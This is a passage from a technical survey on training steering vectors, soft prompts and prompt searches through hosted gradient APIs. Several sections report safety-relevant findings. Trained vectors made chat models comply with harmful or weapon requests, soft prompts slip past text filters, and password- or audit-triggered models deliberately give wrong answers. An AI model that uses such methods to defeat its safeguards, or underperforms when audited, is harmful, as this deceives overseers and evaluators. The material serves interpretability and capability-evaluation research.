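Here the gradient with respect to w is not a sum of activation gradients, because the amount removed depends on both h and w. With h = (2, 1) and w = (1, 0), the edited activation is (0, 1). The gradient of 3·a₁·a₂ with respect to that activation is (3, 0), but the gradient with respect to w is (0, −3). A user could calculate the gradient with respect to w from the activation and gradient at every position, but the host would have to return 32.8 MB per response. If the host differentiates through the edit, it can return only the gradient with respect to w, which takes 33 KB.

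**Divergence from the unsteered model** measures how much the vector changes the whole prediction. Penalizing it on unrelated text could limit side effects. The KL divergence has zero gradient at a zero vector, as it does in attribution patching on the clean prompt, so a user who wants to maximize it can't start there. The host should compute the divergence, because the unsteered probabilities for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens at 500 positions take up 256 MB. BiPO controls divergence with fewer values, by comparing only the log-probabilities of the two given responses with their unsteered values.

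**Change in a later layer** requires no target text. Mack and Turner's post *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes training a vector added at an early layer, such as layer 6, to change the activations at a later layer, such as layer 10, as much as possible. They fix the vector's length because a longer vector could always cause a bigger change. Different random starting vectors lead to different results, and the researcher reads the steered model's output to learn what each vector does.

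A host that only differentiates functions of the logits can't support this objective. To support it, the host must either accept an objective defined on activations or let the user supply a seed gradient at the later layer. For the squared distance, the seed is twice the difference between the steered and unsteered activations at that layer. With 500 positions, the user would download 16.4 MB of activations and upload a seed of the same size for every update. A later section covers which of these objectives a host can support with a list of fixed losses.

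### Running the optimizer on the client or the server

Cao and colleagues use the AdamW optimizer to turn gradients into updates to the vector. AdamW keeps two running averages for each entry of the vector, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square. For a width of 8,192, the vector and these averages take up 98 KB, so either the client or the host can easily store them.

If the client runs the optimizer, each update takes one network round trip. The client sends the text and the current vector (33 KB) and receives the summed gradient (also 33 KB). At a tenth of a second per round trip, 216 updates add about 22 seconds. Queues on a shared service matter more, since a one-minute wait before each request would add 3.6 hours.

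Researchers also train many vectors to find good settings. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes training 32 vectors on Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trying seven layers in the smaller model and nine in the larger. Wu, Yu and colleagues tried 168 settings for each combination of method and objective on their larger models. Testing 168 settings on one concept would take over 6,000 requests, even at 36 updates per setting.

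The client can use any update rule without the host running the user's code or storing anything between calls. This is useful because update rules vary. Mack and Turner rescale the vector to a fixed length and sometimes keep it perpendicular to the vectors already found. Wu, Yu and colleagues draw a random strength for each training step. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) trains one shared vector and a separate strength for each tutor whose style the model should imitate, so the client needs a separate gradient sum for each tutor.

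If the optimizer runs on the server, a whole training run takes one request and waits in the queue once. The host must keep the training data, the vector and the optimizer's averages while the job runs, and save them if the job needs to survive a crash. It must also offer each of these update rules or run code that the user sends. A host that already serves edits and gradients can therefore support client-side training more easily, but server-side training suits large searches over layers and settings.

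### Low-rank adapters and representation fine-tuning

A steering vector makes the same change at every steered position. Two related methods make changes that depend on the activation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small trainable correction, the product of two narrow matrices, to a weight matrix. Low-rank representation fine-tuning (LoReFT) edits the residual stream directly, but only within a few trainable directions. The table uses a width of 8,192 and four directions (rank 4), as Wu, Yu and colleagues chose for the rank.

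| Method | Edited value | Trainable numbers per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h + α·w | 8,192 |
| LoRA | xW + α·x·w₁w₂ᵀ, with W frozen | 65,536 |
| LoReFT | h + α·(h·w₁ + b − h·w₂)·w₂ᵀ | 65,540 |

The summed activation gradient is not enough to train either method. For LoRA, the gradient with respect to w₁ is

α·Σₜ xₜᵀ(gₜw₂),

where xₜ is the input to the weight matrix at position t and gₜ is the gradient at its output. Each gradient has to meet its own input before the sum, so the host must either return both at every position (32.8 MB per response and layer) or return the finished gradients for w₁ and w₂ (262 KB). LoReFT has the same requirement. It also keeps the columns of w₂ at unit length and at right angles to one another, so the optimizer must restore this property after each update.

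Both methods also need the host to compute forward edits from the current activation, so a host that accepts only fixed vectors can't run either method. Wu, Yu and colleagues apply the edits at four layers at once, and an edit at one layer changes the activations that the next edit receives.

A service that trains bias terms might be able to train a steering vector. Adding a bias to the output of an MLP layer has the same effect as adding a steering vector at every position, if the model adds the MLP output directly to the residual stream. Mack and Turner implement their steering vectors as biases of this kind. In models such as Gemma-2, which normalize the MLP output first, the bias and the steering vector have different gradients.

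The more flexible edits did not reliably outperform the steering vector. With RePS, LoReFT scored 0.805 and the steering vector 0.606 on one set of concepts for Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma-3-27B, the steering vector scored 1.269, LoRA 0.982 and LoReFT 0.436. Wu, Yu and colleagues caution that a longer search for settings might help LoRA and LoReFT.

### Whether training beats averaging

These scores come from AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can follow an instruction while including an unrelated concept, such as apple trees, in its response. A judge model gives separate ratings from 0 to 2 for how well the response includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluent it is. The score is their harmonic mean, which is low if any one rating is low. Each set in the table has 500 concepts.

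| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Trained with BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 |
| Trained on likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 |
| Trained with RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 |
| Prompting, with no vector | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |

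Vectors trained on likelihood or with RePS scored more than twice as high as the averaged vector in every set. Part of this gap may come from tuning, since Wu, Yu and colleagues took the averaged scores from an earlier study but searched 72 settings for each of their own methods. ReFT-r1, a trained method from that earlier study, still scored two to three times as high as averaging.

BiPO beat averaging in only one of the four sets, although Cao and colleagues had found it far stronger on Llama-2-7b-chat. Their vector made that model answer 73% of a set of harmful requests, while averaged vectors left the rate at 0%. Wu, Yu and colleagues suspect that comparing with the unsteered model worsens BiPO's results on AxBench, where the unsteered model assigns very low probability to the wanted responses. RePS drops this comparison and does much better, which fits the explanation, but it also changes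 the weighting, the treatment of length and the edit used for suppression.

Prompting, which requires no internal access, beat every vector in the table except one. Vectors did better than prompting when a user tried to override the instructions. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested whether they could stop Gemma-3-27B from following a rule when the user asked it to. A RePS vector scored 0.734 on this test, compared with at most 0.275 for a system prompt.

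Even one gradient per example can produce a better steering vector than averaged activations. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) computed the gradient of the loss for each of two possible next words, such as "she" and "he", and averaged the differences over many examples. With a cross-entropy loss, the result equals the first training step from a zero vector, up to sign and scale, so computing it requires no edits to the forward pass. Across 15 tasks and ten models, gradient vectors changed behavior more effectively, but averaged activations were better at detecting whether a text contained the concept. One likely reason is that a gradient shows what would change the prediction before the word appears, while the activations are collected after the model has processed the word.

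In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand compared averaging with Mack and Turner's method on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about risky AI behavior. Mack and Turner's vectors steered more strongly than averaged ones and transferred better between question sets.

Ayyub and Strand also tested a shortcut that replaces the training run. They looked for the small change at the early layer that has the largest effect on the later layer, assuming that the network between them is linear. The usual method is to multiply a vector repeatedly by the Jacobian between the two layers and then by its transpose. The second multiplication is a vector-Jacobian product, so the host must accept seed gradients at internal layers. The shortcut took about 15 forward passes per pair of layers and performed nearly as well as the trained vectors, which were modestly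 better on generated text.

Mack had reported the opposite result for what should be nearly the same vectors. He wrote in the discussion under the post that the top eigenvectors of the objective's Hessian did nothing interesting on Qwen-1.8B. When the objective uses squared distances and the starting vector is zero, this Hessian is twice the Jacobian's transpose times the Jacobian, so its eigenvectors are the directions the shortcut is meant to find. Mack tried one prompt on a much smaller model, which may explain the difference.

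### Where trained vectors fail to generalize

Success on the training text is weak evidence that a vector represents a general behavior. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a separate vector for each sentence and the model reproduced the sentences almost perfectly. Such a vector may encode little beyond that sentence, so researchers have to test vectors on new prompts.

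Some of Mack and Turner's vectors passed this test. They trained one on a single arithmetic problem, and it raised Qwen-1.8B's accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%. On Qwen-14B-Chat, they trained 32 vectors on one dangerous request about a weapon, which the model normally refuses. Most of the vectors only reworded the refusal, but two made the model comply, and it kept complying in longer conversations about other weapons. Subtracting one of these two vectors made the model refuse to explain how to tie shoes.

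Vectors can also damage the model's knowledge. A third vector made the model treat every question as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a wolf, the steered model recommended raw fish, which doesn't work in the game. The unsteered model gave the right answer, bones, when the question mentioned Minecraft. Cao and colleagues found little such damage from four BiPO vectors, which changed accuracy on a general knowledge test by at most half a percentage point. Their vectors also steered two other models fine-tuned from the same Llama-2 model, one of them in Chinese.

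A training objective can reward something other than the intended behavior. The objective for the tutor vectors used log-probabilities that were not divided by response length, so long responses produced larger differences and influenced the loss more. At full strength, the vector pushed the model to keep generating text when it should have stopped. RePS divides by length to prevent this kind of bias.

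Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that the effects of averaged vectors vary from one input to the next and are unreliable for many behaviors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* notes that such vectors had shown limited transfer to free text when built from multiple-choice questions. According to *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026), training a vector instead involves more settings to tune and produces a vector that is harder to interpret.

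A vector that generalizes may still be weak evidence of how the model normally works. One reader of Mack and Turner's post objected that training can push activations outside the range that real text produces, so the vector would show what the network can be made to do, which may differ from what it does on its own. Another participant replied that the method had recovered hidden behaviors that Mack and Turner had trained into a model. It did not find the subtler ones they tried. The same participant considered the problem worse for trainable input vectors, since gradient descent on these can make even a network with random weights output a chosen fact.

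## Optimizing prompts: gradients at embeddings and token choices

Researchers can optimize the prompt instead of adding a steering vector. In soft-prompt tuning, they train vectors that take the place of tokens. In discrete prompt search, they look for real tokens, using gradients to choose which ones to try. Both methods need gradients at the input embeddings, but they differ in what else the host must allow.

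### Training vectors in place of tokens

A soft prompt is a sequence of trainable vectors, each the same length as a token's embedding. The vectors need not match any token in the vocabulary. The training loop is the same as for a steering vector, with two differences. The client sends the vectors and their positions along with the text, and the host inserts them among the tokens' embeddings before running the model. The host also returns a separate gradient for each vector instead of one sum over positions.

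For a soft prompt of 20 vectors, each with 8,192 four-byte numbers, every update sends 655 KB in each direction. The host has to run each update from the first layer, whereas with a steering vector it can save computation by starting from a middle layer. It can reuse earlier results only for text before the soft prompt, because later tokens attend to the soft prompt.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested soft prompts on five sizes of T5, a Google language model, using eight language-understanding tasks. The performance of soft prompts came closer to that of full fine-tuning as the models grew. In the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched full fine-tuning while training over 20,000 times fewer parameters per task. Most runs used prompts of 100 vectors, but the largest model did well with one.

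Soft prompts also transferred better than full fine-tuning to most new kinds of text. A model trained on questions about Wikipedia articles had an F1 score on textbook questions of 66.8 with a soft prompt and 54.3 with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning was slightly better on two of the six new datasets.

Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for up to 30,000 updates. With 100 vectors of 8,192 numbers, running the optimizer on the client would mean sending 98 GB in each direction, so for a run this long it is better to keep the optimizer on the server. Because the model's weights never change, a host can also run soft prompts from different users in the same batch.

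A soft prompt can be a single new word inside an ordinary sentence. The 2025 position paper *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* proposed this method, called neologism learning. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added "Give me a ___ answer" to questions for Gemma-3-4B-IT, with the new word in the blank. They trained its vector on 2,100 examples of each of seven kinds of response, such as flattering, wrong or single-sentence answers. On average, the word closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual responses and the examples. It did worst on long answers, closing 36% of the gap.

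### Ranking every possible token

Discrete prompt search starts from real tokens and replaces them one at a time. Suppose a position holds token a, with embedding eₐ, and the gradient of the objective M there is g. Replacing a with token b changes the embedding by e_b − eₐ, so the estimated effect is

M(b) − M(a) ≈ (e_b − eₐ)·g.

This is the attribution patching formula with a token swap as the patch. The term eₐ·g is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates requires only e_b·g. If E is the embedding matrix, with one row per token, the product Eg gives the score of every token in the vocabulary.

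*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) applied this estimate to a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. The paper represented each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 and differentiated with respect to that list. This gives the same result because the model multiplies the list by the embedding matrix E to get the embedding, so the gradient at the list is Eg. For a prompt of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, the estimate can rank every single-token swap with one forward and one backward pass, whereas testing them all would take about 2.56 million forward passes.

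In a small example, the vocabulary has three tokens with two-number embeddings, and M = 3·a₁·a₂ as before. The current token is "cat", and the gradient at its embedding is (3, 6).

| Token | Embedding | Score e·g | Estimated change in M | True M | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (current) | (2, 1) | 12 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| dog | (0.5, 3) | 19.5 | +7.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| fish | (3, 1.5) | 18 | +6 | 13.5 | +7.5 |

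The gradient ranks "dog" first, but switching to "dog" lowers M, while switching to "fish" more than doubles it. At "cat", each unit of a₂ adds 6 to M because a₁ is 2. "Dog" has a much larger a₂, but its a₁ is only 0.5, so each unit of a₂ adds only 1.5.

A soft prompt can avoid this problem by taking small steps and computing a new gradient after each one, but a token swap has to cover the whole distance at once. Searches over tokens therefore use the ranking only to choose a shortlist, then run the model on each shortlisted prompt.

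*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi et al., 2020) searched this way for prompts for BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in blanks in text. To classify film reviews, it placed the same few "trigger" tokens between each review and the blank. At each step, it ranked replacements for one trigger token, tested the top 10 or 100 on a separate batch of reviews and kept the best.

The prompts were strange but effective. RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly with the trigger "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. The search raised BERT's accuracy from 63.2% to 82.3%. Trying the different search settings took two days on eight GPUs.

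### What the host must accept and return

| | Soft-prompt tuning | Discrete prompt search |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Vectors mixed with tokens | Tokens only |
| Result of the backward pass | The gradient at each trainable vector | The gradient at each replaceable token, or a list of the best candidates |
| Embedding matrix | Useful for starting from real words | Necessary for ranking, on the client or the server |
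| Extra forward passes | Few | Many, preferably in batches |

For discrete search, the user can download the embedding matrix once and rank tokens locally. With 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers per embedding, the matrix takes up 2.1 GB at two bytes per number. A host that prefers not to release the matrix can do the ranking itself. Shin and colleagues note that this takes as many multiplications as computing the model's output scores. For a 20-token prompt, the best 256 candidates at each position take up about 41 KB, compared with 10 MB for the scores of the whole vocabulary.

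The host should accept token IDs as well as text. A search might choose the token "exam" followed by the token "ple", but if the user sends the result as text, the tokenizer may encode it as the single token "example". The model would then run on a different prompt from the one the search tested.

For soft prompts, the host must specify where the vectors enter the model. Gemma models, for example, multiply each embedding by a constant before the first layer. A vector inserted after this step would need to be much larger to have the same effect.

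Chat templates complicate both methods. A template is the fixed text that software adds around each message, including markers for where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If the host always adds it, users can place vectors only inside their own message, but some experiments need more control. For example, when Hewitt and colleagues asked the model for synonyms of a trained word, they wrote the first words of its reply themselves so that it would continue with a list. A prompt optimized without the template may also stop working once the host adds it. The host should therefore let users submit the complete token sequence, or at least return the sequence it ran so that users can match gradients to tokens.

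An input filter that reads text can't check a soft prompt, which contains no text. Converting each vector to the nearest token produces text, but that text is an unreliable guide to what the prompt does. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) proposes that for any task and any chosen text, some soft prompt performs the task well and still converts to that text. A host that wants to filter soft prompts would do better to check the model's output.

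In discrete search, the filter can check every candidate prompt, but a filter that rejects odd wording would have rejected AutoPrompt's best trigger. The host should report which candidates it blocked. If it silently edited them instead, researchers would receive scores for prompts they hadn't submitted.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, considers soft prompts a realistic attack only when a deployed model offers the access they require. A gradient service would offer that access, so a host may want to limit it to approved researchers.

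### Finding text that activates a neuron or feature

The objective can also be an activation inside the model. Researchers who study image models have long optimized images to see what a neuron responds to. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted the idea to text. Maximizing the activation alone produces gibberish, so they subtract a penalty for unlikely text:

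L = f − λ·H,

where f is the activation, H is the average cross-entropy of the prompt's tokens (how poorly the model predicts each one from those before it), and λ sets how much fluency matters.

Swapping a token affects H by changing both the model's predictions for later tokens and how predictable the token itself is. The gradient at the embedding captures only the first effect. The second follows from log-probabilities the model already computed at the previous position, so it requires no gradient. A host that returns these log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, or includes them in its own ranking, gives the search a better shortlist.

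The right value of λ varies from neuron to neuron, so the algorithm, evolutionary prompt optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts and scores each with a different λ. At each step, it makes 32 single-token changes to each prompt and keeps the best result for each λ. Over 300 steps, this takes 2,400 backward passes and 76,800 forward passes. A run took about 200 seconds on one GPU with 12-token prompts and Pythia-12B. If each round trip to a hosted model takes a tenth of a second, sending each candidate separately would add over two hours, while sending two batched requests per step would add one minute.

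One neuron in layer 10 responded strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and combinations such as "ie for example", which rarely occur in ordinary text. At comparable fluency, its prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best examples from 500 million tokens of training text. But the results depended heavily on the random starting prompt, with the highest activation ranging from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs. For random directions in the residual stream, scanning 100 million tokens of real text worked slightly better than the search when Thompson and colleagues required ordinary fluency.

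The results are stronger for sparse autoencoder features. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested EPO on 205 features from Gemma and Llama models. Among reasonably fluent prompts, EPO beat the strongest examples from a text collection on 95% of features and GPT-4o on 97%, even though GPT-4o had seen those examples and a description of the feature. The search also showed that one feature's description was misleading, because the feature responded mostly to the number "1". A variant that periodically used a second language model to rewrite the less important tokens beat standard EPO on 60% of features.

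Graham and colleagues also trained models to give wrong answers whenever a password appeared in the prompt, then searched for the password by maximizing the probability of wrong answers. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and never found a two- or three-token password. If only the complete password has an effect, finding one of its tokens doesn't improve the objective and so can't guide the search.

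An objective based on the model's internal activations worked much better on a related model, which gave wrong answers when the prompt suggested that someone was auditing it. Maximizing the probability of wrong answers never produced text resembling the real trigger. Graham and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the trigger from the model's activations, and maximized the activation along the probe's direction. The resulting prompts caused wrong answers almost every time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger would not have.

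### What an optimized prompt reveals about the model

The objection that trained steering vectors may show only what someone can make a model do applies to optimized prompts too. An optimized prompt can even learn answers from its own training data. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained soft prompts to make BERT complete facts such as a person's place of birth. Accuracy on facts outside the training data was 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt and 31.1% for handwritten prompts. But soft prompts trained on a copy of BERT with random weights, which contains no learned facts, also produced some right answers.

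Most of these came from learning the most common answer, and others came from clues in names, such as "BMW" in the name of a car. Using real tokens doesn't prevent this. One AutoPrompt prompt made BERT answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person had held.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen tested how much of the prompts' accuracy came from BERT rather than from the prompts' training data. They set aside every fact that a simple classifier or a retrained random model could predict from that data. On the remaining 23,493 facts, soft prompts scored 33.0% and handwritten prompts 24.3%. On the facts set aside, the gap was much larger, at 75.6% to 41.5%. Soft prompts therefore seem to recover some extra knowledge from BERT, but much of their advantage comes from the training data. A researcher using a hosted model can't randomize its weights, so the random-model control would require the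 host to serve a copy with random weights. The simple classifier needs only the training data and can run locally.

The objection is stronger for vectors trained on a single text. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) showed that one trained input vector can make a model reproduce a long passage, even one of random words. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model can use such a vector as it would use the text, and found that it mostly can't. Adding the vector lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions even when the original text was in the prompt, and performance collapsed almost entirely when the model had to write out its answers. Blocking attention to the vector in the early layers restored the model's abilities. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector works by "brittle steering" and doesn't store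 the passage's meaning in a form the model can use.

One reply is to turn the soft prompt into words and test those. Replacing each vector with the nearest token usually fails. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that this produces gibberish and loses all of the soft prompt's improvement. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) reports that no trained translator yet converts soft prompts into words reliably.

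Hewitt and colleagues asked the model what each trained word meant, then replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. The descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, nearly as much as the words did, but were less reliable for some concepts. For example, a word trained to make the model say "like" more often closed the whole gap, while its description closed only 32%.

Some of the model's explanations work even though they don't make sense to people. Gemma suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. The training therefore led to a way of shortening answers that works in ordinary text but that a person would be unlikely to try.

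The objection matters less for capability evaluations, because evaluators want to know what someone could make the model do. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that developers increasingly justify deploying a model by showing that it can't do something dangerous. That justification fails if a better prompt could bring out the ability. Nordby proposes using soft prompts in these evaluations because they leave the weights unchanged and so are less likely than fine-tuning to add new abilities. He measures how accessible a behavior is by the smallest number of soft-prompt vectors that brings the loss below a chosen threshold, or by the number beyond which more vectors stop helping.

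In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, a soft prompt of four vectors was enough to make the model repeat a single token almost perfectly. Soft prompts worked much less well for chess. In the 70-million-parameter model, the loss on chess moves fell from 2.99 with no soft prompt to 0.99 with 512 vectors, then stopped falling. Even the best soft prompt rarely produced legal moves, so most of the improvement probably came from learning chess notation.

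The number of vectors needed also depends on how well training went. With 16 vectors, the largest model had a higher loss when repeating a five-token string (1.40) than a nine-token string (0.56), which Nordby attributes to unstable training. A failed soft prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Nordby argues that a model trained by gradient descent can't hide how it works from soft prompts, but his experiments didn't include models trained to hide an ability. The password models in ContextBench would be a natural test, since Graham and colleagues searched them only for real tokens.

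## Choosing the objective: fixed losses, weighted log-probabilities or user code

The methods described so far take gradients of many kinds of objective, from the log-probability of a single token to the activation of a single neuron. A host could offer a list of fixed losses, let users supply weights for the log-probabilities in the loss, or run users' own code.

Fixed losses are enough for most of these methods if users can give each output token its own weight, including a negative one. They are not enough for objectives defined on internal activations. However flexible the loss is, attribution also requires the host to return gradients at activations or inputs. Two commercial services accept custom losses but do not return these gradients.

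### Cross-entropy on target tokens

Cross-entropy is the standard loss for training language models. The user supplies a text and a target token for each position, and the host sums the targets' log-probabilities and negates the result. Some services initially support only this loss. For example, according to HPC-AI's *TrainingClient API Reference*, the forward call supports only cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy alone is enough for training a steering vector or soft prompt to elicit a given response, and for attribution studies that use the log-probability of the correct answer. It is also enough for studies that use the logit difference, because the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients. The user requests the gradients for "Mary" and "John" separately, then subtracts one from the other.

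Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.60 and "John" a probability of 0.03. These are the derivatives with respect to the logits:

| Objective | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | All other logits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "Mary" | 0.40 | −0.03 | −0.37 |
| Log-probability of "John" | −0.60 | 0.97 | −0.37 |
| First row minus second row | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The last row is exactly the derivative of the logit difference. The price is a second backward pass and a second download.

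The subtraction also works on finished attribution scores, unless the host has already taken their absolute values. The user also needs to know whether the host sums the token losses or averages them. For a 500-token response, averaging makes every gradient 500 times smaller, so a researcher checking that integrated gradients add up to the true change in the summed loss would get a total 500 times too small.

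### Giving each log-probability a weight

A more flexible loss lets the user name several tokens at each position and attach a number to each:

M = Σₜ Σₖ wₜₖ · log p(xₜₖ),

where xₜₖ is the k-th token named at position t and wₜₖ is its weight. Tinker, a service that the AI company Thinking Machines runs for fine-tuning open-weight models, has a loss of this form. The example in Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy* names 20 tokens per position and uses a larger model's probabilities as the weights, which trains the smaller model to imitate the larger one.

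For the John and Mary sentence, the user gives "Mary" a weight of 1 and "John" a weight of −1 at the last position, and sets every other weight to zero. The normalizing term, log Σ exp(zⱼ), is the same for both tokens and cancels, so one backward pass gives the exact gradient of the logit difference. Tinker's loss has a minus sign in front, so its users would get the negative of this gradient.

More generally, the derivative of M with respect to the logit of token j at one position is

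wⱼ − W·pⱼ,

where W is the sum of the weights at that position and pⱼ is the token's probability. If the weights sum to zero, the second term disappears and the weights act directly on the logits.

No choice of weights can produce the gradient of a single raw logit. The derivatives in the formula always sum to W − W = 0 over the vocabulary, whereas the derivatives of a raw logit sum to 1, because they are 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. For example, adding 5 to every logit raises a raw logit by 5 but leaves every log-probability unchanged. Logit differences don't have this problem.

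Some services accept only one target token per position. A user can instead send the prompt twice, once with "Mary" as the target and once with "John", and add the two weighted gradients. Baseten's *Loss functions* documents a service that accepts one or more targets at each position, as Tinker does.

Losses designed for reinforcement learning can serve the same purpose. Thinking Machines' *Loss functions in Tinker* gives the importance-sampling loss as

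−Σₜ exp(log pₜ − log qₜ)·Aₜ,

where qₜ is the probability the token had when the model generated it, and Aₜ is a number the user sets, positive to encourage the token and negative to discourage it. If the user enters the token's current log-probability for log qₜ, the exponential equals 1 and the gradient is that of a weighted log-probability, with a minus sign. If the user enters 0 instead, the exponential equals the token's probability, so the loss becomes a weighted sum of probabilities.

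Other reinforcement-learning losses are riskier to reuse. PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how far the ratio pₜ/qₜ can influence training, and Tinker originally fixed the limits at 0.8 and 1.2. If the ratio is 1.3 and Aₜ is positive, the loss no longer depends on the model's output, so every gradient is zero. This helps keep training stable, but an attribution user could mistake the zero gradients for evidence that no part of the model matters.

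### Custom losses without running the user's code

A weighted sum of log-probabilities is a linear objective, but some objectives are nonlinear. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the capital of France, where the user wants to compare the model's probabilities for only the four answer letters. The loss divides the correct letter's probability by the total for all four and takes the negative logarithm.

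Tinker supports such losses without sending the user's function to the server:

1. The server runs a forward pass and returns the log-probabilities of the tokens the user named.
2. The client computes the loss from them on the user's own machine.
3. The client differentiates the loss with respect to each log-probability.
4. The server runs the model again and backpropagates a weighted sum of the log-probabilities, using those derivatives as the weights.

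The result is the exact gradient of the user's loss. Let f be the loss, ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ the log-probabilities it depends on, and a any tensor in the model that affects them. By the chain rule,

∂f/∂a = Σᵢ (∂f/∂ℓᵢ)·(∂ℓᵢ/∂a).

The client sends the numbers cᵢ = ∂f/∂ℓᵢ, and the server treats them as constants. The server's own loss is S = Σᵢ cᵢℓᵢ, so its gradient is

∂S/∂a = Σᵢ cᵢ·(∂ℓᵢ/∂a),

which is the same sum. Tinker uses this to train weights, but the proof holds for any tensor a. A host that returned gradients at activations or input embeddings could support custom losses in the same way.

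Suppose the model gives the four letters probabilities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, and the second letter is correct. The probabilities add up to 0.75, so the second letter's share is 0.40/0.75 = 0.533, and the loss is −log 0.533 = 0.629. The derivative of the loss with respect to each letter's log-probability is that letter's share, minus 1 if the letter is correct.

| Letter | Probability | Share of the four | Derivative of the loss |
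|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| B (correct) | 0.40 | 0.533 | −0.467 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.067 |

We can check the derivative by raising the log-probability of B by 0.01 and keeping those of the other three letters fixed. The derivative predicts that the loss will fall by 0.00467, and it actually falls by 0.00465.

The derivatives sum to zero, so they are also the derivatives with respect to the four logits, and the logits of all other tokens get zero. Ordinary cross-entropy on B would spread a further 0.25 over the rest of the vocabulary. An attribution study using cross-entropy would therefore credit parts of the model that make it more likely to answer with one of the letters without helping it choose the right one.

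Tinker's cross-entropy loss already contains a minus sign, so the client has to reverse the signs to get this gradient. North-Shore-AI's *Tinkex.Training.CustomLoss*, a version of the client in another programming language, sets each weight to minus the derivative. Here the weights are −0.133, 0.467, −0.267 and −0.067. The method therefore works only if the host accepts negative weights, even though ordinary fine-tuning uses only 0 and 1.

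The weighted sum matches the user's loss only in its gradient at the current point. In the example, the sum is −0.508 and the loss is 0.629, so a user who needs the loss itself can use the value computed on the client. Like any seed gradient, the weights are valid only for the current activations, so they have to be recomputed at each step of integrated gradients and after each steering-vector update. The integrated-gradients steps are independent, so the host can return the log-probabilities for all of them in one batch. Each steering-vector update depends on the previous one, so a run of 216 updates would need 432 round trips, two per update.

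A user who has only plain cross-entropy can apply the same formula by requesting each ∂ℓᵢ/∂a separately, multiplying it by cᵢ and adding up the results. For BiPO, the steering method that compares two responses, this requires no extra backward passes, because each response needs its own anyway. It also saves the second forward pass, since the user can scale the two gradients after receiving them. But Hanna and colleagues' year-completion task has 100 possible two-digit endings, so it would need 100 backward passes instead of the one needed with weighted log-probabilities.

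### What the extra forward pass costs

According to Thinking Machines, a custom loss takes 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and up to 3 times as long. Fireworks' *Loss Functions* gives about the same figures for a rival service that works the same way.

The factor of 1.5 follows from the number of passes. Tinker trains small LoRA adapters and leaves the original weights frozen, so the backward pass does not compute gradients for those weights and takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass. A built-in loss therefore takes about as much computation as two forward passes, and the extra forward pass raises the total to three. Full fine-tuning also takes about three, because it computes a gradient for every weight. This two-to-three ratio agrees with Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, which puts LoRA's computation at about 67% of full fine-tuning's. Attribution also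 leaves the weights frozen, so the factor of 1.5 should apply there too.

The longer delay probably comes from scheduling. Thinking Machines' *Under the Hood* explains that a pool of machines processes requests from many users in lock-step cycles. If a user waits for one result before sending the next request, the result arrives just after the following cycle has begun, so the new request has to wait for the cycle after that. The two operations then take three cycles instead of one. A custom loss causes this delay because the client needs the log-probabilities before it can compute the derivatives.

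A host could avoid the second forward pass by keeping the first one's intermediate values while the client works. But those values would occupy GPU memory until the client replied, which could take indefinitely long if the connection were slow or broken.
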